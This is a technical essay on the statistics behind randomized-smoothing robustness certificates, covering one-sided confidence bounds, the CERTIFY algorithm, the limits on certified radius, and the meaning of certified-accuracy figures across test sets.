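The traditional definition of a confidence interval requires coverage of at least the stated level at every value of the parameter, as Agresti and Min (2001) explain in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*. The approximate bounds are designed instead to have coverage close to the stated level, which is what Brown and colleagues look for. Among other measures, they average coverage over all values of p from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals do very well on that measure, even in small samples.

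Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only to people who insist on guaranteed coverage. Their view is reasonable for someone who estimates many unrelated proportions. A nominal 95% interval with 98% coverage is longer than necessary, and slightly low coverage for some proportions can balance slightly high coverage for others. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, in a comment published with the article, agree that the interval is too conservative for practical use.

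Other commentators disagreed. George Casella wrote that an interval that does not maintain its stated coverage is defective. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta rejected the premise that too much coverage is as bad as too little. They also found that the extra length of guaranteed intervals was mostly negligible for two exact alternatives to Clopper-Pearson.

The case for the guarantee is stronger in certification. An average over all p weights every value between 0 and 1 equally, but a well-trained classifier has many test images with p_A close to 1. For an image with p_A = 0.947, the Jeffreys bound has an error rate of 0.43% with 100 samples, and being too conservative for other images does not lower that rate. A certificate is a claim about one image, so its error guarantee has to hold for that image's unknown p_A.

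The guarantee also loosens the bound only slightly at the usual sample sizes. Thulin shows that the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is farther from the true proportion than the Jeffreys bound by about 1/(2n) on average, almost regardless of p and α. With 100,000 samples, that is 0.000005. For p near 0.99, about 1,000 extra samples, or 1% more computation, would make up the difference.

Brown and colleagues add that even people who want a guarantee can do better than Clopper-Pearson, which is true of two-sided intervals. Agresti and Min explain that inverting a single two-sided test is less conservative than inverting two one-sided tests at half the level each, and several exact intervals use this by dividing the error unequally between the two ends. Thulin finds that this makes them behave oddly. With some, for instance, a 90% interval can extend outside the 95% interval from the same data.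 A one-sided bound has only one end, so the error cannot be divided differently, and the argument above shows that no other rule of its kind can give a higher value.

### Why an exact bound is still conservative

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. Its coverage is still usually above 1 − α. A count from n runs has only n + 1 possible values, and so does the bound. The probability that the bound exceeds the true p can come close to α only when p is just below one of those values.

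Voráček illustrates this with n = 2 and α = 0.05. The lower bound is 0 for zero votes, 1 − √0.95 ≈ 0.025 for one vote, and √0.05 ≈ 0.224 for two votes. The last two values come from the formulas for a single vote and a unanimous vote.

If p is between 0.025 and 0.224, the bound exceeds p only when both votes go to the class, which has probability p². Just below 0.224, this probability is almost the permitted 0.05. At p = 0.1 it is only 0.01, so coverage is 99%. If p is 0.224 or more, the bound never exceeds p, because no outcome gives a bound above 0.224. Coverage is then 100%, even though the user was willing to accept a 5% error rate.

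The same thing happens with realistic error rates. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, the highest possible bound is 0.933, so coverage is 100% for every p above that. The classifier is most confident on images with p in this range, and the cap on the bound also caps the radius that CERTIFY can report for them. For p nearer the middle of its range, the possible bounds are closer together relative to the width of the distribution, and coverage is closer to 1 − α.

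### A randomized bound with exact coverage

It is possible to use up the whole of α by adding one more random number. Voráček proposes this for smoothing and credits the idea to work by W. L. Stevens from 1950. After counting the votes, draw a number W between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and compute

L_W(k) = the smallest p for which P(K > k) + W·P(K = k) > α.

When W = 1, this is the ordinary bound. A smaller W includes only part of the probability of the observed count, so the test rejects more values of p and the bound rises. As W approaches 0, the bound approaches the ordinary bound for k + 1 votes. For 70 votes out of 100 and α = 0.001, the bound therefore lies between 0.543 and 0.554. The left-hand side increases with p, so a program can find the bound by bisection.

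Coverage is exactly 1 − α for any true p below 1. The possible counts can be laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, starting with the highest, where each count has a block as long as its probability. Sampling the votes selects a block with probability equal to its length, and W then selects a uniformly random point inside that block, so the point is uniformly distributed on the line. Its position is P(K > k) + W·P(K = k), where k is the observed count. The bound exceeds p when this position is less than α, which happens with probability exactly α.

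With n = 2, α = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the block for two votes runs from 0 to 0.25. The ordinary rule can only reject p for a whole block, and this one is longer than 0.05, so the rule never rejects p. The randomized rule rejects p for the first fifth of the block, that is, when both votes go to the class and W is at most 0.2. This has probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

Voráček's own proof divides the counts into those that never cause an error, those that always do, and one borderline count for which W determines whether an error occurs. A misprint reverses the inequality that places α between two tail probabilities, but the calculation that follows is correct.

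He also proves that, among all bounds with coverage of at least 1 − α, randomized or not, the randomized bound has the greatest probability of exceeding any value q below the true probability p, such as one half. The proof treats the bound exceeding q as the rejection of q in a test against p. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test at level α rejects q when the data are sufficiently more likely under p than under q. The ratio of the two probabilities rises with every additional vote, so the best test rejects for high counts and uses a random draw at the borderline count, as the randomized bound does. This test is the same for every p above q, so the bound is best for all of them.

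The randomized bound helps most when p is close to 1. Suppose that p is 0.99 and the goal is to show with 100 samples that it is above 0.95. The ordinary bound can never show this because it cannot exceed 0.933, while the randomized bound succeeds in about 6% of attempts. On images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Voráček found that the randomized bound mostly helped at large radii, where the ordinary bound makes the number of certified images drop sharply. When votes are less one-sided and the usual 100,000 samples are used, the improvement is tiny, because the bounds for k and k + 1 votes differ by only about 0.00001.

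One objection is that two people with identical votes can report different bounds. If both obtain 100 votes out of 100, but one draws W = 0.9 and the other W = 0.1, their bounds are 0.934 and 0.955, and their radii are 1.51σ and 1.70σ. The difference comes only from W, not from the classifier or the image. If W is 0.001 or less, the bound is 1 and the radius is infinite, which is almost certainly false. Exact coverage makes such results unavoidable, because the bound must exceed p with probability α however close p is to 1.

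The guaranteed error rate is also an average over W, so it no longer applies once W is known. A rule that always used W = 0.1 would give a unanimous vote a bound of 0.955, and for p just below that value it would be wrong in almost 1% of repetitions, ten times the permitted rate. Larger values of W offset this in the average, but someone who has drawn W = 0.1 knows that their certificate relies on a less strict bound.

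Fixing W at one half removes the randomness and gives the mid-P bound. Its error rate can exceed α but never 2α. Agresti and Coull recommend the two-sided version as a practical standard, and Brown and colleagues argue that the Jeffreys interval closely approximates the mid-P interval. Thulin points out that one step of their argument wrongly treats the inverse of a sum of two functions as the sum of their inverses. The two bounds differ noticeably for a unanimous vote: with 100 votes, the mid-P bound is 0.940 and the Jeffreys bound is 0.947.

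Randomization also makes cheating easier. With the ordinary bound, an unscrupulous user could repeat the sampling until a favourable count appeared, but each attempt would require n runs of the classifier. Drawing a new W takes almost no computation, and a few thousand draws on a unanimous vote would usually produce an infinite radius. Publishing the seed of the random number generator before sampling would prevent this, although the reported radius would still depend partly on W, which is unrelated to the image.

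## From a vote count to a certified radius

CERTIFY combines the Clopper-Pearson bound with the radius formula. Given an image x, a base classifier f, a noise level σ, an error rate α and two sample sizes n₀ and n, it takes these steps:

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies of x and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes k for the candidate.
3. Compute the lower bound L(k) on the candidate's probability at error rate α.
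4. If L(k) is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L(k)). Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues use n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 by default. Certifying one ImageNet image takes 110 seconds on their hardware, and the second batch accounts for 99.9% of the runs.

CERTIFY uses 1 − L(k), the largest value the bound allows, for the runner-up's probability p_B. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) then reduces to σΦ⁻¹(L(k)).

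### Why a wrong guess costs only an abstention

Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues gives a guarantee for CERTIFY that corresponds to the one for PREDICT. With probability at least 1 − α over the noise, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and a radius such that g returns that class for every change to the input shorter than the radius.

We prove this by holding the first batch fixed, which makes the candidate a fixed class with some true probability p. The second batch is independent of how CERTIFY chose the candidate, so the count k is binomial, and L(k) is at most p with probability at least 1 − α. If this bound holds and CERTIFY does not abstain, then p is at least L(k), which is above one half, so the candidate is the most likely class. Every other class has probability at most 1 − L(k), and the radius theorem applies with these two bounds. The probability of error is at most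 α for every possible first batch, so it is at most α overall.

The proof does not require the first batch to pick the right class. If the candidate is not the most likely class, its probability is at most one half, and CERTIFY returns it only if the bound exceeds its true probability, which happens with probability at most α. Otherwise CERTIFY abstains. The candidate could also come from another source, such as f's output on the clean image, provided that nobody looks at the second batch before choosing it.

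Wrong guesses are common only when the resulting loss in certified radius is small. With two classes at probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a first batch of 100 samples picks the wrong one about 2% of the time, and CERTIFY then misses a radius of about 0.24σ. At 0.51 and 0.49, the guess is wrong about 42% of the time, but the missed radius is only about 0.013σ.

The error rate α applies to all runs, including those that end in abstention, not just to those in which CERTIFY issues a certificate. For example, if two classes are almost exactly tied and n = 100, CERTIFY returns a class in about 0.09% of runs. This is within the permitted rate, but the bound is too high in all of those runs.

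### Choosing and bounding on the same votes

The bound excludes the first batch because the count of a batch's most frequent class is not binomial. The coverage proof would therefore not apply if we used a single batch both to choose the class and to compute the bound.

When two classes are nearly tied and 100 samples are drawn, the class with more votes reaches the 66 that CERTIFY needs in 0.18% of runs, nearly twice the permitted rate. PREDICT would exceed the permitted rate in the same way if it used a one-sided test.

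With a single batch, the error rate can at most double, however many classes there are. The probability that a class with true probability p receives enough votes for a bound above one half is 0 at p = 0, at most α at p = 1/2, and convex in between, so it is at most 2pα for p up to 1/2. If p_A is below one half, summing over all classes gives at most 2α. If p_A is at least one half, the wrong classes contribute at most 2(1 − p_A)α ≤ α, and a bound above p_A for the top class contributes at most another α. A single batch is therefore valid if the bound uses α/2 instead of α.

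This affects the algorithm in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024), which uses the same votes to choose the class and to bound its probability at the full α. So its error rate is guaranteed to be at most 2α rather than α, but the excess is negligible for images with p_A near 1, where no wrong class comes close to leading.

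At the usual sample sizes, using a separate batch of 100 to choose the class barely reduces the certified radius. Whether to use a separate batch matters more with small budgets. If 200 runs are available and every vote agrees, a single batch at α/2 gives a radius of 1.78σ, while an even split between choosing and bounding gives 1.50σ. Using 10 runs to choose and 190 to bound gives 1.80σ, but with a greater risk of choosing the wrong class.

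### One input in full

Suppose f labels 98 of the first 100 noisy copies of an image "fox", so "fox" becomes the candidate. These votes are not used again. Of the next 100,000 copies, f labels 99,000 "fox" and 1,000 something else.

The observed share is 0.99, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so plugging the share into the formula would give a radius of 2.33σ, with no guarantee. The Clopper-Pearson bound at α = 0.001 is 0.98899, which leaves at most 0.01101 for all other classes together. CERTIFY returns "fox" with a radius of 2.29σ. For σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.145, which is 1.6% smaller than the plug-in radius of 1.163.

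More samples could recover only this 1.6%. The true distance to the nearest image that changes g's answer may be much larger than the certified radius, because that radius must hold even for the worst base classifier with the given p_A. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which f returns a different class only in a band around x. In this case g gives the same answer everywhere, but the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero, even with p_A known exactly.

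### When PREDICT answers and CERTIFY abstains

Suppose 100 noisy copies give 45 votes for "fox", 15 for "dog" and 40 spread thinly over other classes. The two-sided p-value for 45 heads in 60 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.00013, so PREDICT returns "fox" at α = 0.001.

If CERTIFY obtains the same counts in its second batch, it must abstain because its lower bound for "fox" is about 0.30, which is below one half. Any sensible lower bound computed from 45 votes in 100 would also be below one half. Larger samples do not help. If the true probabilities are 0.45 and 0.15, the bound approaches 0.45 as n grows, so CERTIFY abstains almost every time.

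Yet with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.15, the theorem guarantees that g is robust at this image within a radius of 0.46σ. CERTIFY does not certify this radius because it assigns all the remaining probability to one rival class. A separate upper bound on p_B could recover some of the radius, but it would require a second confidence statement.

### The ceiling for a unanimous vote

The lower bound for a unanimous vote is α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

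R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This ceiling applies even if f returns the same class for every input, which makes the true radius infinite. The table gives the ceiling for two error rates, along with the radius for a vote share of 99%, all in multiples of σ.

| Samples n | Unanimous, α = 0.001 | Unanimous, α = 0.000001 | 99% of votes, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 2.21 | 1.98 |
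| 10,000 | 3.20 | 2.99 | 2.21 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 3.64 | 2.29 |

The ceiling rises slowly with n. With ten times as many samples, 1 − α^(1/n), which is approximately ln(1/α)/n, becomes about ten times smaller. Because the tail of a normal distribution is so thin, each tenfold step in the table raises the ceiling by only about 0.6σ to 1.1σ. For large n, the ceiling grows roughly in proportion to the square root of ln n.

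Certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence requires about 218,000 samples, which is ln(1000) divided by 0.0000317, the probability of exceeding 4 standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues put the number at about 10⁵, which is the right order of magnitude, but 100,000 samples reach only 3.81σ. A radius of 5σ requires about 24 million samples. At 110 seconds per 100,000 runs, certifying a single ImageNet image at that radius would take over seven hours.

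When the vote is not unanimous, extra samples soon add little to the certified radius. The radii in the last column approach 2.33σ, the value for p_A = 0.99, and are already close to it at n = 100,000. Large samples therefore help mainly with images for which f almost always returns the same class.

### Why certified-accuracy curves end in a cliff

A certified-accuracy curve plots, for each radius, the share of test images that CERTIFY labels correctly with at least that radius. The curves of Cohen and colleagues decline gradually and then drop abruptly to zero, because all images with unanimous votes receive the same radius, R_max. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the drop occurs at 0.95 for σ = 0.25, at 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and at 3.81 for σ = 1. It reflects the sample size and does not show where the classifier becomes vulnerable.

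The ceiling is also useful for checking published results. In their summary table, Cohen and colleagues report certifying 19% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.50. Under their standard settings, the radius cannot exceed 1.91 at that noise level, so either the table has the wrong σ or this result used a larger sample. A radius of 2.0 is well below the ceiling for σ = 1.00.

In a recent example, *Double Down on Defense* certifies image hashes with a smoothed classifier that decides whether an uploaded image matches a stored reference, using σ = 0.10, n = 5,000 and α = 0.001. The largest radius these settings can certify is 0.2993. With the full defence, the reported mean radius over 300 pairs is 0.2993 for seven of the eight hashes and 0.2987 for the other. Nearly every pair for the seven hashes must have received a unanimous vote, so the radius can't be used to compare their robustness.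 Increasing n to 100,000 would raise the radius certified by a unanimous vote to 0.381.

One of the seven, C-PDQ, also classifies every pair of unrelated images in the test as a match. A matcher that always returns "match" reaches the ceiling automatically, so its large certified radius is not evidence that it is useful.

### Why α matters less than n

For a unanimous vote, the bound α^(1/n) depends only on the ratio ln(1/α)/n. Squaring α doubles ln(1/α), which has the same effect as halving n. Lowering the error rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore requires only twice as many samples for the same radius. At n = 100,000, this change in α lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, whereas keeping α at one in a thousand and using a tenth of the samples lowers it to 3.20σ.

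When some votes go to other classes, the bound lies about z√(p(1 − p)/n) below the observed share p of n votes, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Reducing α from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises z only from 3.09 to 4.75, so about 2.4 times as many samples keep the gap the same. For 99,000 votes out of 100,000, this reduction in α lowers the radius from 2.29σ to 2.27σ.

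Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to it. They also plotted projections of how the accuracy would change with n. They drew no new samples for these and assumed that each class would keep its observed share of the votes.

### Certifying with far fewer samples

Seferis and colleagues measured how much a small n reduces the certified radius. They certified every 20th test image of CIFAR-10 and every 100th of ImageNet at α = 0.001, using the classifiers released by Cohen and colleagues. The table shows the average certified radius for some of their settings.

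| Data and noise level | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

Across all seven classifiers, using 1,000 samples instead of 10,000 reduces the average radius by 13% to 30%, and using 100 reduces it by 45% to 56%. Much of this follows from the ceiling, which falls by 23% with 1,000 samples and by 53% with 100. According to the abstract, the radius commonly falls by about 20% with one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples, which is a fair summary for 1,000 samples but not for 100.

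To explain the pattern, Seferis and colleagues derive a formula for the average radius at sample size n as a fraction of the radius with unlimited samples:

average radius at n / average radius at infinity ≈ 1 − Θz/√n.

Here Θ is 1.64 if p_A is at least 0.8 for all images, and 2 if p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With Θ = 1.64 and α = 0.001, the fraction is about 0.49 for n = 100, 0.84 for n = 1,000 and 0.95 for n = 10,000. The noise level σ cancels out, so the relative loss should not depend on it.

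The derivation replaces exact quantities with approximations at four points:

- The textbook normal bound stands in for the Clopper-Pearson bound.
- The radius computed from the average bound stands in for the average radius.
- A power formula published by Haim Shore in 1982 stands in for Φ⁻¹, and a first-order expansion simplifies the result.
- For Θ = 1.64, a function of p_A that measures the relative loss counts as constant between 0.8 and 1.

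The last step is the weakest. The function stays between about 10 and 13 from p_A = 0.8 to 0.99, but it is about 21 at 0.999 and grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Histograms from Seferis and colleagues show that most images have p_A close to 1, where the normal approximation is also worst. The formula still predicts the averages reasonably well. It predicts a loss of 48% when the number of samples falls from 10,000 to 100. Seferis and colleagues describe this as slightly more than they observed, which is true of most of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, but the three ImageNet classifiers lost between 51% and 56%.

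They also estimate the loss in certified accuracy from using finitely many samples. To certify a given radius with unlimited samples, CERTIFY needs p_A to exceed some threshold p₀. With n samples, the threshold rises by z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), which is at most z/(2√n). If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the share of images in this gap is at most z/√n. This bound is 31 percentage points for n = 100, 10 for n = 1,000 and 1 for n = 100,000.

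In Seferis and colleagues' experiments at σ = 0.5, the loss averaged over all radii stayed below this limit, but the loss at a single radius can exceed it. Cohen and colleagues certify 12% of ImageNet images at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.00 and 100,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 2.46, so certified accuracy at radius 3.0 falls to zero. That is a loss of 12 percentage points, and the limit allows for only 10. Seferis and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for every model.

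None of these approximations affects the validity of a certificate from a small sample, because the bound itself is still exact. Seferis and colleagues also propose profiling a classifier with as few as 100 samples per image, then using the formula to estimate how much a larger sample would add to the radius. The approximations do affect this extrapolation, and the resulting radius is an estimate without a guarantee.

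### Thresholds far below one half

A safety filter may use a threshold other than one half. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a filter that flags harmful combinations of text and image. They add Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replace some words in the text. The smoothed filter flags the pair if the probability of an "unsafe" output under this noise exceeds a threshold τ of 0.000046, or about 1 in 22,000.

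For attacks on the image alone, the certified radius is the one given earlier for keeping a probability above a chosen level, which is now τ:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With τ = 1/2 the second term is zero, which gives the usual radius. With τ = 0.000046, Φ⁻¹(τ) is −3.91, so every radius grows by 3.91σ. The Clopper-Pearson bound again replaces p_A, here with n = 10,000 and α = 0.01. No selection batch is needed because the class to certify is always "unsafe".

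With the lower threshold, 4 "unsafe" votes out of 10,000 are enough to put the bound above τ and certify a radius of 0.14σ. A majority rule with these settings requires more than 5,100. If the probability of "unsafe" is one half, the radius is 3.91σ with the lower threshold and zero under the majority rule. A unanimous vote certifies 7.22σ instead of the majority rule's 3.31σ.

Delattre and colleagues report a mean image radius of 3.99 when only the image is attacked, and 3.76 when the attacker may also append one token (a word or piece of a word) to the text. If σ is 1.0, the larger of the two noise levels in their accuracy curves, a radius of 3.99 corresponds to a lower bound on p_A of only 0.53. An image with that bound would have a radius of 0.08 under a majority rule, so nearly all of its reported radius comes from the choice of threshold.

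The main text of their paper explains that a lower threshold gives a larger radius but tolerates weaker confidence, while an appendix calls the guarantee conservative and says that it requires a highly confident classifier. The main text's description fits the formula, since staying above 0.0046% is a much weaker requirement than staying above 50%. The filter is conservative only in that it flags a pair on very slight evidence, and it will also flag a harmless pair if f classifies more than 1 in 22,000 noisy copies as unsafe.

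"Safe" decisions are correspondingly hard to certify, because certification would require an upper bound below τ on the probability of "unsafe". Even if none of 10,000 runs returns "unsafe", the upper bound at α = 0.01 is 0.00046, which is ten times τ.

The certificate also concerns the exact probability at the attacked input, which a deployed filter can only estimate. Near the edge of the certified radius, this probability may be barely above τ. In that case, a filter that runs 10,000 sampled copies would get at least one "unsafe" output only 37% of the time. Getting one with 99% probability would take about 100,000 runs. Delattre and colleagues needed about 156 seconds for 10,000 runs on one input with an H100, a high-end graphics processor, so 100,000 would take about 26 minutes.

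## What the error rate means for certified accuracy

The error rate α applies to one input, but papers on smoothing usually report one certified accuracy for a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues, for example, report 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which g returns the correct label on every altered version within r. It is fixed for a given g and test set, but nobody can compute it exactly. Approximate certified accuracy is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label with a radius of at least r. It depends on the noise draws, so a second run can give a slightly different number.

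Approximate certified accuracy can be too high because CERTIFY sometimes issues a false certificate. It can also be too low because the certified radius is usually smaller than the true one, so CERTIFY often fails to certify an image on which g is robust. Voráček calls a false claim of robustness a type-1 error and a false claim of non-robustness a type-2 error. The parameter α limits only type-1 errors. Missed certificates are far more common than false ones, so approximate certified accuracy is usually lower than the true certified accuracy.

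A certificate guarantees that the label is stable, not that it is correct. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports both the share of images that are certified and the share that are certified and correctly classified. For a large image model on ImageNet at radius 0.25, these are 79% and 55%. About 24% of the images therefore have a certified wrong label, which does not count as an error under α.

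### Four claims about a test set

Readers of a certified-accuracy figure may have any of four claims in mind.

| Claim | What α guarantees |
|---|---|
| The certificate for one given image is valid. | CERTIFY issues a false one with probability at most α. |
| All certificates for m images are valid. | At least one is false with probability at most mα. |
| Few of the certificates are false. | The expected number of false ones is at most mα, but their share has no fixed limit. |
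| g has high certified accuracy on new images. | Nothing, unless the test images are a large enough random sample. |

The error rate α applies only to a claim about a single image, and only if someone chose that image before seeing the results. A person who certifies 10,000 images and then picks the most surprising certificate has had 10,000 chances to find a false one.

If the noise is sampled independently for each image, the probability of at least one false certificate among m images is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. For α = 0.001, this limit is 39% for 500 images and more than 99.99% for 10,000. The 99.9% confidence in each certificate therefore does not extend to the full list of certificates for the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 images.

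### A lower bound on certified accuracy

Theorem 6 of Cohen and colleagues turns the reported share into a lower bound on certified accuracy. Let m be the number of test images and Y the number that CERTIFY labels correctly with a radius of at least r. Let G be the unknown number of images on which g is correct and robust at r. For any ρ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise,

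G/m ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

The new error rate ρ applies to the statement about the whole test set, while α still applies to each image.

To prove this, consider the B = m − G images on which g is wrong or not robust at r. If CERTIFY returns the correct label for one of them with a radius of at least r, the certificate is false. By Proposition 2, this happens with probability at most α. Let F be the number of such false certificates. F is a sum of B independent variables that are each 0 or 1, with mean at most α and variance at most α(1 − α), provided that α is at most one half. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of this kind can rise above its mean. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

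F ≤ αB + √(2Bα(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.

The other Y − F certified images are correct and robust, so G ≥ Y − F. We now insert the bound on F, writing B as m − G in the first term and replacing it by m, its largest possible value, under the root. Moving the term αG to the left gives

(1 − α)G ≥ Y − αm − √(2mα(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)) − ln(1/ρ)/3,

and dividing by (1 − α)m gives the theorem.

A reported certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images means Y is 245. With α = ρ = 0.001, the three subtracted terms are 0.5, 2.6 and 2.3 images, or 5.4 in total. Subtracting them from Y leaves 239.6, and dividing that by 0.999 gives 239.8. Since G is a whole number, it must be at least 240, so certified accuracy is at least 48.0%.

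Bernstein's inequality works well here because false certificates are rare, so their count varies little. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the variance, so using it would mean subtracting about 42 images, for a lower bound of only 41%.

The proof requires independent noise for each image. If a program reuses the same noise for every image to save time, the expected number of false certificates among m images is still at most αm, but they may occur together. For 500 images and α = 0.001, the probability of five or more false certificates could then be as high as 10%, compared with 0.02% under independence.

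### An exact count and the ImageNet comparison

We can also use the binomial distribution directly instead of Bernstein's inequality. With independent noise, the number of false certificates is stochastically no larger than a binomial count with m trials and success probability α. For m = 500 and α = 0.001, that count is at least 4 with probability 0.0017 and at least 5 with probability 0.0002. At ρ = 0.001, we can therefore assume at most 4 false certificates. Subtracting them from 245 leaves 241, or 48.2%, one image more than Theorem 6 gives.

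With 10,000 images, the exact limit is 21 false certificates. A reported 49% then becomes 48.8% by either method.

The exact count also covers all radii at once. A false claim at any radius r can only come from an image whose returned radius is false, and with probability at least 99.9%, at most 4 of the 500 images have one. Subtracting 4 images from every point of a certified-accuracy curve therefore gives a lower curve that holds at all radii simultaneously with at least that probability. Theorem 6 applies to one radius at a time, so Cohen and colleagues describe their corrected curve as valid pointwise.

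They plotted this corrected curve next to the uncorrected one for 500 ImageNet images, with σ = 0.25 and α = ρ = 0.001. They call the difference negligible because the two curves almost overlap, so elsewhere they report only approximate certified accuracy.

The formula lowers their certified accuracy by 1.0 to 1.1 percentage points at every radius. The difference is hard to see on a plot, but it matters more where certified accuracy is low. For example, the 12% they report at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.00 would fall to 10.9%, about a tenth less. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the correction is only about 0.2 points, so their comparison there with a deterministic method, whose certificates have no sampling error, is fair even without it.

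### When false certificates could be a large share

If CERTIFY runs on 10,000 images at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates can be as high as 10. That is a small share if 5,000 certificates are valid. But if g is correct and robust at the chosen radius on only 100 images, the other 9,900 could produce 9.9 false certificates on average. About 9% of the certificates would then be false even if CERTIFY certifies all 100 robust images, and about 17% if it certifies only half of them. If g is robust on none of the images, any certificate CERTIFY issues is false.

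This situation is most likely at large radii, where few images qualify. For most of the certificates to be trustworthy, α must therefore be smaller when certified accuracy is low.

For some purposes, a limit on the average number of false certificates is enough. Zargarbashi and colleagues use certificates on 200 to 500 images to calibrate a check that takes much less computation because it runs the classifier only once. They want this check to approve a flipped prediction for at most 5% of future inputs on average. In a footnote, they first treat all the certificates as correct, then state that at most 0.1% of the calibration images have a false certificate, which would raise the limit to 5.1%.

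The 0.1% rate of false certificates is an average, so the rate in a single test can be higher. One false certificate among 500 images is 0.2%. The conclusion still holds because the 5% limit is also an average over images and noise, so adding the average rate of false certificates is enough.

### Why false certificates are rarer than α allows

The worst case requires every non-robust image to have a top-class probability just below the value needed for radius r, but most images have probabilities far from that value.

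With σ = 0.5, r = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the image qualifies for the radius if p_A is at least Φ(1), or 0.8413. If p_A is just below this, CERTIFY wrongly certifies the radius with probability close to 0.001. At p_A = 0.84, the probability is about 0.00001. At p_A = 0.83, a wrong certification would require a vote share more than 12 standard deviations above its mean, which will never happen in practice.

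If the values of p_A are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the expected number of false certificates at radius 0.5 is about 0.006 for 10,000 images, compared with 10 in the worst case. This estimate averages the probability of a false certificate over all images below the threshold. False certificates would be common only if p_A were almost exactly at the threshold for many images.

This calculation concerns one radius chosen in advance. The individual radii that CERTIFY returns are too large more often. For most images with p_A well inside the range from 0.5 to 1, the Clopper-Pearson bound exceeds p_A in nearly 0.1% of runs, so a list of 10,000 radii may contain several larger than the true p_A supports. The excess is tiny, averaging about 0.0015σ at p_A = 0.9 in the runs where the bound is too high.

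Even then, the certificate is false only if an altered image within the returned radius changes g's answer, and that answer may stay the same well beyond the radius that the true p_A supports.

### Making all certificates valid together

Some uses require every certificate in the list to be correct, for example if an attacker can search the list for a false one. The simplest solution is to run CERTIFY on each of the m images at error rate α/m. The probability of any false certificate is then at most α by the union bound. This Bonferroni correction remains valid even if the program reuses the same noise across images.

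Dividing α = 0.001 equally among 10,000 images gives each image an error rate of one in ten million. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the largest radius that CERTIFY can return from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Keeping the radius for a unanimous vote at 3.81σ would require about 2.3 times as many samples.

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) uses the Bonferroni correction so that many certificates hold simultaneously, and mentions Holm's correction as a strictly better alternative when each certificate is a hypothesis test. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on until a test fails. If CERTIFY certifies 4,900 of 10,000 images at a fixed radius, the last comparison uses about α/5,100 instead of Bonferroni's α/10,000. Holm's method gains little here because doubling such a small error rate barely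 changes the vote count required.

The usual practice of certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 is adequate for a published average but hard to justify for a published list of certificates, because the correction has so little downside.

### The error from choosing test images

Theorem 6 accounts only for the randomness of the noise samples, so its bound applies only to the 500 images that Cohen and colleagues certified, which were every 100th image of the ImageNet validation set. Another 500 images would have a different certified accuracy even if every estimate of p_A were exact.

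If 245 of 500 randomly chosen images (49%) are certified, the 95% interval for the certified share of the population is roughly 44.5% to 53.5%. With 10,000 images and the same share certified, the interval extends about 1 point on either side of 49%. Using more noisy copies per image does not reduce this sampling error.

One more Clopper-Pearson bound can cover the noise and the choice of images together. Let q be the probability that g is correct and robust at radius r on a random new image. CERTIFY returns the correct label with at least this radius for such an image with some probability π, which is at most q + α(1 − q). If the test images and their noise are independent, Y is binomial with m trials and success probability π. A lower bound L on π therefore gives

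q ≥ (L − α)/(1 − α).

For 245 of 500 images at 95% confidence, L is 0.452 and q is at least 45.2%. The choice of images accounts for almost all of the drop from 49%, and noise accounts for less than 0.1 percentage points. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on q is about 42%. This strengthens the conclusion that noise errors are negligible, but it also means the reported 49% is a rough figure for ImageNet images in general.

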